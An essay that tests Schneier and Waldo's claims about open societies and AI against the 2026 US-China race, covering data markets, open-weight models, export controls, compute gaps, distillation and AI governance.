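By 2026, the debate had shifted from shoppers' records and street cameras to data inside companies and institutions, including operating records, private databases and the output of machines and sensors. These are now the scarce data, according to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief by staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. China's government is trying to bring them into use. In 2020 it declared data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and in 2023 it set up a National Data Administration to develop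 a national data market. Local governments run exchanges where companies can list data sets for sale.

Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, reported more than 500 petabytes (500 million gigabytes) of "high-quality" data sets by September 2025. But storage space is a poor measure of training value, since video takes up far more room than text. At roughly four bytes a token, all the text that DeepSeek used for its base model would fill only about 0.06 petabytes.

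China's data is weaker in quality and access. As of 2023, 85% of the data on the country's open government platforms was incomplete, and USCC staff describe many data sets on local exchanges as duplicate or low-quality. The largest exchanges each trade a few billion yuan of data a year, in a market analysts put at over 200 billion. Most companies that trade data still do so privately. The big technology companies regard their data as a competitive advantage and are reluctant to share it, especially since the government began its crackdown on the industry in 2020. Companies also don't know who legally owns much of the data. In June 2026 the government stopped approving new securities backed by data, partly because of doubtful lending standards. People in the industry said the underlying data was unlikely to earn much money.

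Critics of Lee raised the same problems in 2018 and 2019, when they asked whether China's data were usable. The Chinese government can order data to be collected, but it has found it harder to make companies share good data with one another. Its power may even be part of the problem, since companies that fear the state have a reason to keep their records to themselves.

The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that Beijing was also speeding up work on a national supply of Chinese-language data, including large text collections, technical standards and rules for their use. Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race*, cites analysts who see language data as a "more winnable" contest for China than advanced chips, which the United States restricts, but who say the data are still scarce and uneven in quality. The country that Lee compared to Saudi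 Arabia thus lacks enough good Chinese text, despite its data on a billion people's payments and takeaway orders.

### Data for robots

China's best chance of a data advantage may be in embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots or vehicles. A robot learning to pick up a box needs examples of movement and touch, and the web contains few of them. State-funded centres where people train robots have opened in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Hubei and elsewhere, and the online retailer JD has launched an exchange for such data. China also has a vast number of factories and industrial robots, which produce more data as they work. USCC staff call this manufacturing base a structural advantage that China could build on, but that depends on factories being more willing to share their records than the technology companies have been.

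If the forecast comes true, it will support part of Lee's claim, that a country can gain from having more data of the right kind. It won't show that surveillance of citizens helped AI. A record of how a mechanical arm gripped a box is training data but not surveillance data, and a democracy with enough factories, robots and public money could collect it too. The two kinds can overlap, because data that a government gathers and standardises for industry also become easier for its security services to use. In that case, industrial data would be helping surveillance rather than the reverse.

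## Does open research beat secret research?

Schneier and Waldo expected open research to outdo secret research, so they doubted that China would win even if its data were better. They thought AI had more in common with computer design than with the moon landing or the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. As evidence that the field was open, they listed software that anyone could download in 2019, including Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, and called it state of the art.

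The word "open" covers four things in this debate. An open society protects free speech and limits what the state can do to its citizens. Open research means publishing methods and results so anyone can check and build on them. Free software tools such as PyTorch let people design and train a network, but don't include a trained one. Open weights are a trained model's parameters, which a company releases so others can run or alter the model without paying to train it. The title of the 2019 essay refers to open societies, but its argument is about published research and its evidence is free software.

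Many people call open-weight models "open source". *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves that term for models released with their training data and code, such as OLMo from the American institute Ai2. Meta's Llama and the best-known Chinese models don't qualify. Outsiders can adapt them but can't repeat their training.

### The 2023 essay on language models

Schneier and Waldo (2023) applied their argument to language models in *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter*, published in the online magazine Slate in May 2023. Meta had released the code for a model called LLaMA that February, and someone soon leaked the model itself. Programmers shrank it, sped up its training and found they could customise it on a mid-priced laptop in a few hours. Schneier and Waldo concluded that this would take power away from the large technology companies. "Bigger may be better", they wrote,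 but smaller was often good enough. They also cited a leaked memo in which a Google engineer judged that the open-source community had an overwhelming lead over the big companies.

More than three years later, the most capable models still come from companies that keep their weights private. The essay suggests why. Most of the open models it listed were built on LLaMA, so the people with laptops depended on a training run that Meta had paid for. Schneier and Waldo also conceded that open source "isn't very good at original innovations", although the community could be overwhelming once it had picked one up. This claim is weaker than their 2019 view, when they expected open research to outdo secret research. It has also held up better, since open models have spread very widely while staying a little behind.

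### American labs closed up and Chinese labs opened

Schneier and Waldo wrote in 2019 that research teams freely published their algorithms, but the leading American labs now guard their methods as well as their models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the USCC, traces this secrecy to the discovery of scaling laws. Once everyone knows that larger training runs produce better models, a lab's advantage lies in expensive know-how, such as which data to mix and how to keep thousands of chips working together when some fail. Companies protect this knowledge as trade secrets, and keeping the weights private helps them do so, although Meta was the notable exception.

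Chinese labs took a more open approach. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Xinhua is China's state news agency, but the ranking came from outside China.

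Chinese models have also become the most popular open ones. In August 2025, they overtook American models in total downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A year later, Hugging Face reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models over six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. These figures come from Zhang (2026), *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, in Global Times, another state outlet.

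Downloads are a poor measure of capability. The most downloaded model in late 2025 was a small one for captioning videos. Downloads are also not a very good measure of usage, since one company's servers may fetch the same model many times. A widely cited estimate from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has also changed as people repeated it. Luong gives it as 80% of American start-ups building on Chinese models, whereas Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, gives it as up to 80% of developers who use open-weight tools. The second group is much smaller, and the second version is easier to believe.

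The captioning model is still a good example of what Schneier and Waldo had in mind. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, made it by further training a model from its competitor Alibaba. Luong describes this as a feedback loop in which each company's improvement becomes the starting point for others, and no company has to repeat the costly first stage of training. Some of the ideas also spread back to the United States. DeepSeek helped make the mixture-of-experts design standard in leading models, though it did not invent it. The design saves compute by activating only the relevant part of a model for each input. DeepSeek also published the reinforcement-learning method behind R1.

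China is not an open society, but its government has promoted open-source technology since its 2017 AI plan, partly to reduce the country's dependence on foreign companies. The labs also have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, and a little-known lab can attract staff, investors and users by giving away a good model. The Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT (2026) reports that many Chinese developers keep their models open to gain users. A company in the lead has more to lose by giving its models away, so openness may be partly a result of being behind. That makes it harder to tell whether openness helps anyone catch up.

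### Signs of a Chinese retreat

China could stop releasing its AI models openly once doing so no longer gives it an advantage, and Beijing has begun to consider limits. In July 2026, commerce ministry officials consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Foreigners could still have used the models as an online service, which would have left Chinese AI about as open to them as ChatGPT is.

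The rules the ministry proposed on 16 October were milder. They would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, and would cover deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad. But open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and technology already public through open releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November.

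How much this matters depends on how officials treat unreleased models, because the exemption protects only what is already public. The government has left itself room to retreat from openness, but so far the labs haven't stopped releasing their models openly. In late November, People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported that Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the largest open-source model in the world.

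### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead vary with the method. In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, or about three months, while Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Test scores can understate the gap if the trailing model was trained for the tests, and they leave out models that a lab has built but not released. Even so, both estimates put China behind by months rather than years.

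The gap in compute is much larger. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much as China, and writes that the gap is widening. China is short of advanced chips, not electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States.

Washington has deliberately widened this gap by banning exports of the most advanced chips to China. Chinese labs have to rent or smuggle them, or make do with domestic ones, which Beijing wants them to buy anyway. According to USCC's April 2026 *China Bulletin*, DeepSeek reportedly ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limited software when it turned to Huawei's chips. Asia Society Policy Institute's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", but one that makes engineers spend a lot of time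 adapting models to Chinese chips. Wang expects these chips to take at least another decade to approach the leading American ones.

One way for Chinese labs to keep up with less compute is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A lab sends a large number of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can pass on skills that the competitor used a great deal of compute to develop, without access to the weights. The USCC bulletin notes that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have all been accused of doing this on a large scale. Wang also counts distillation among the reasons China has stayed close.

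If the accusations are true, the Chinese models are weaker evidence that open research can catch up with secret research, because part of their ability would have come from closed labs that didn't mean to share it. Distillation also lets others copy some of a model's abilities when a company sells access to it, even if the company keeps its methods secret.

### Why the race doesn't settle the argument

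Testing whether openness helps would require comparing labs that have similar compute, money, data and staff but differ in whether they publish their work. The United States and China differ in all of those resources. Chinese labs are behind, but China has a seventh of the compute of the United States, so they might be behind however they organised their research. They are only months behind, which could mean that openness works. But efficient engineering and distillation would produce the same result, and catching up is also easier once someone else has shown that a thing can be done.

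The effect of data is just as hard to isolate. China's surveillance records have not put it ahead, but nobody can tell from the standings whether it would be further behind without them. American labs also have private data, which according to Luong includes search results, social media feeds and specialised collections such as scientific publications.

Wang's explanation of the American lead offers some support for open societies, though not for open research. American companies attract many of the world's best AI engineers, including Chinese ones, with higher pay, more compute and talented colleagues. American founders also have less to fear from their government than Chinese founders, who remember how Beijing turned on Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2020. If this is right, an open society can help a country lead even when its best labs publish little. Wang used to think that China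 was better placed in the long run but has become less sure.

### Who can afford to compete

Schneier and Waldo said in 2019 that groups with a variety of resources could do AI research. Open weights have made this truer for adapting models, but it is mostly false for training a frontier model. *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, a later essay on Schneier's website, puts the computing cost of a single competitive training run at more than $100 million and says the necessary expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies.

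Costs have since grown enormously. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent at least $350 billion on AI facilities and equipment in 2025, according to an estimate Luong cites. The same source put spending by China's major cloud companies below $40 billion, although another estimate went as high as $98 billion. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. The comparison is rough because much of the American companies' spending goes on serving customers rather than on research, but developing frontier AI is clearly no longer cheaper than developing the atom bomb. Schneier and Waldo were right that it wouldn't take a government laboratory, but they didn't foresee that private companies would build something on a larger scale.

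New competitors keep appearing. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big Chinese companies from other parts of the technology industry that are building their own language models, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. But these companies are wealthy, while a university department can improve a released model or discover a better training method and still have no way to try the method at full scale.

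### The first nuclear power and the first AI power

The 2019 essay also cited the history of nuclear weapons to argue that whoever leads first won't necessarily dominate. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. America's monopoly lasted four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe in that time.

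The history supports Schneier and Waldo, but it is weaker evidence for open research. It shows only that secrecy can fail, because the Soviet Union caught up through its own secret programme and by stealing secrets.

Another problem with the comparison is that AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can help to design its successors. Few people outside the field were discussing this in 2019. A country with the best models could use them to improve its next models faster than its rivals could improve theirs, and its lead would compound.

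Whether faster AI research would widen a country's lead depends on whether the lead is measured in time or in capability. Suppose one country is six months ahead and AI then triples the speed of research. If the follower gets the same speed-up six months later, it still reaches each stage six months after the leader. But the leader now makes three times as much progress in those six months, so the gap between what the two countries' systems can do is much larger. For the lead to grow in months as well, something has to stop the follower from taking the same path. It might lack compute, for example, or the leader might keep its best models for internal use so that nobody else can distil them.

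Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. This might be because AI is already speeding up its own development, but more compute or better data could also explain it. Even if AI does some of the work faster, a lab may still have to wait for experiments to run or for someone to have a good idea.

*Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) is a podcast partly about recursive self-improvement (RSI), or AI that builds better AI. Lambert reported that both speakers were very uncertain about where AI was heading. The nuclear precedent can't settle the matter, because nuclear technology didn't speed up its own development.

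### Governing AI is a different contest

*Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026) offers another version of the claim that open societies are at a disadvantage. Gardels, who edits the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, uses "rule" to mean govern. He argues that no Western institution has the authority to control dangerous AI. Scientists issue warnings, legislators are slow, and people suspect company leaders who ask for regulation of wanting to shut out competitors. In China, he argues, the Communist Party can impose limits and will resist any machine that threatens its power.

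Like George Soros's warning about repression, Gardels's argument is not about who builds the best AI. Open societies could lead in building AI and still govern it badly, so Gardels, Schneier and Waldo could all be right. Gardels's main evidence is a list of threats published by China's minister of state security, which begins with political and ideological security. The list shows what the Party wants to control, but not whether the Party would also protect people from harms that don't threaten it. Gardels partly answers that question when he writes that in China aligning AI with humans means aligning it with the Party.

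China's open-weight models are a problem for the argument. The Party can order a company to stop releasing models, but it can't recall copies already downloaded abroad. Schneier and Waldo wrote in 2023 that governments could no longer control the development of open models and would have to regulate how people used them.
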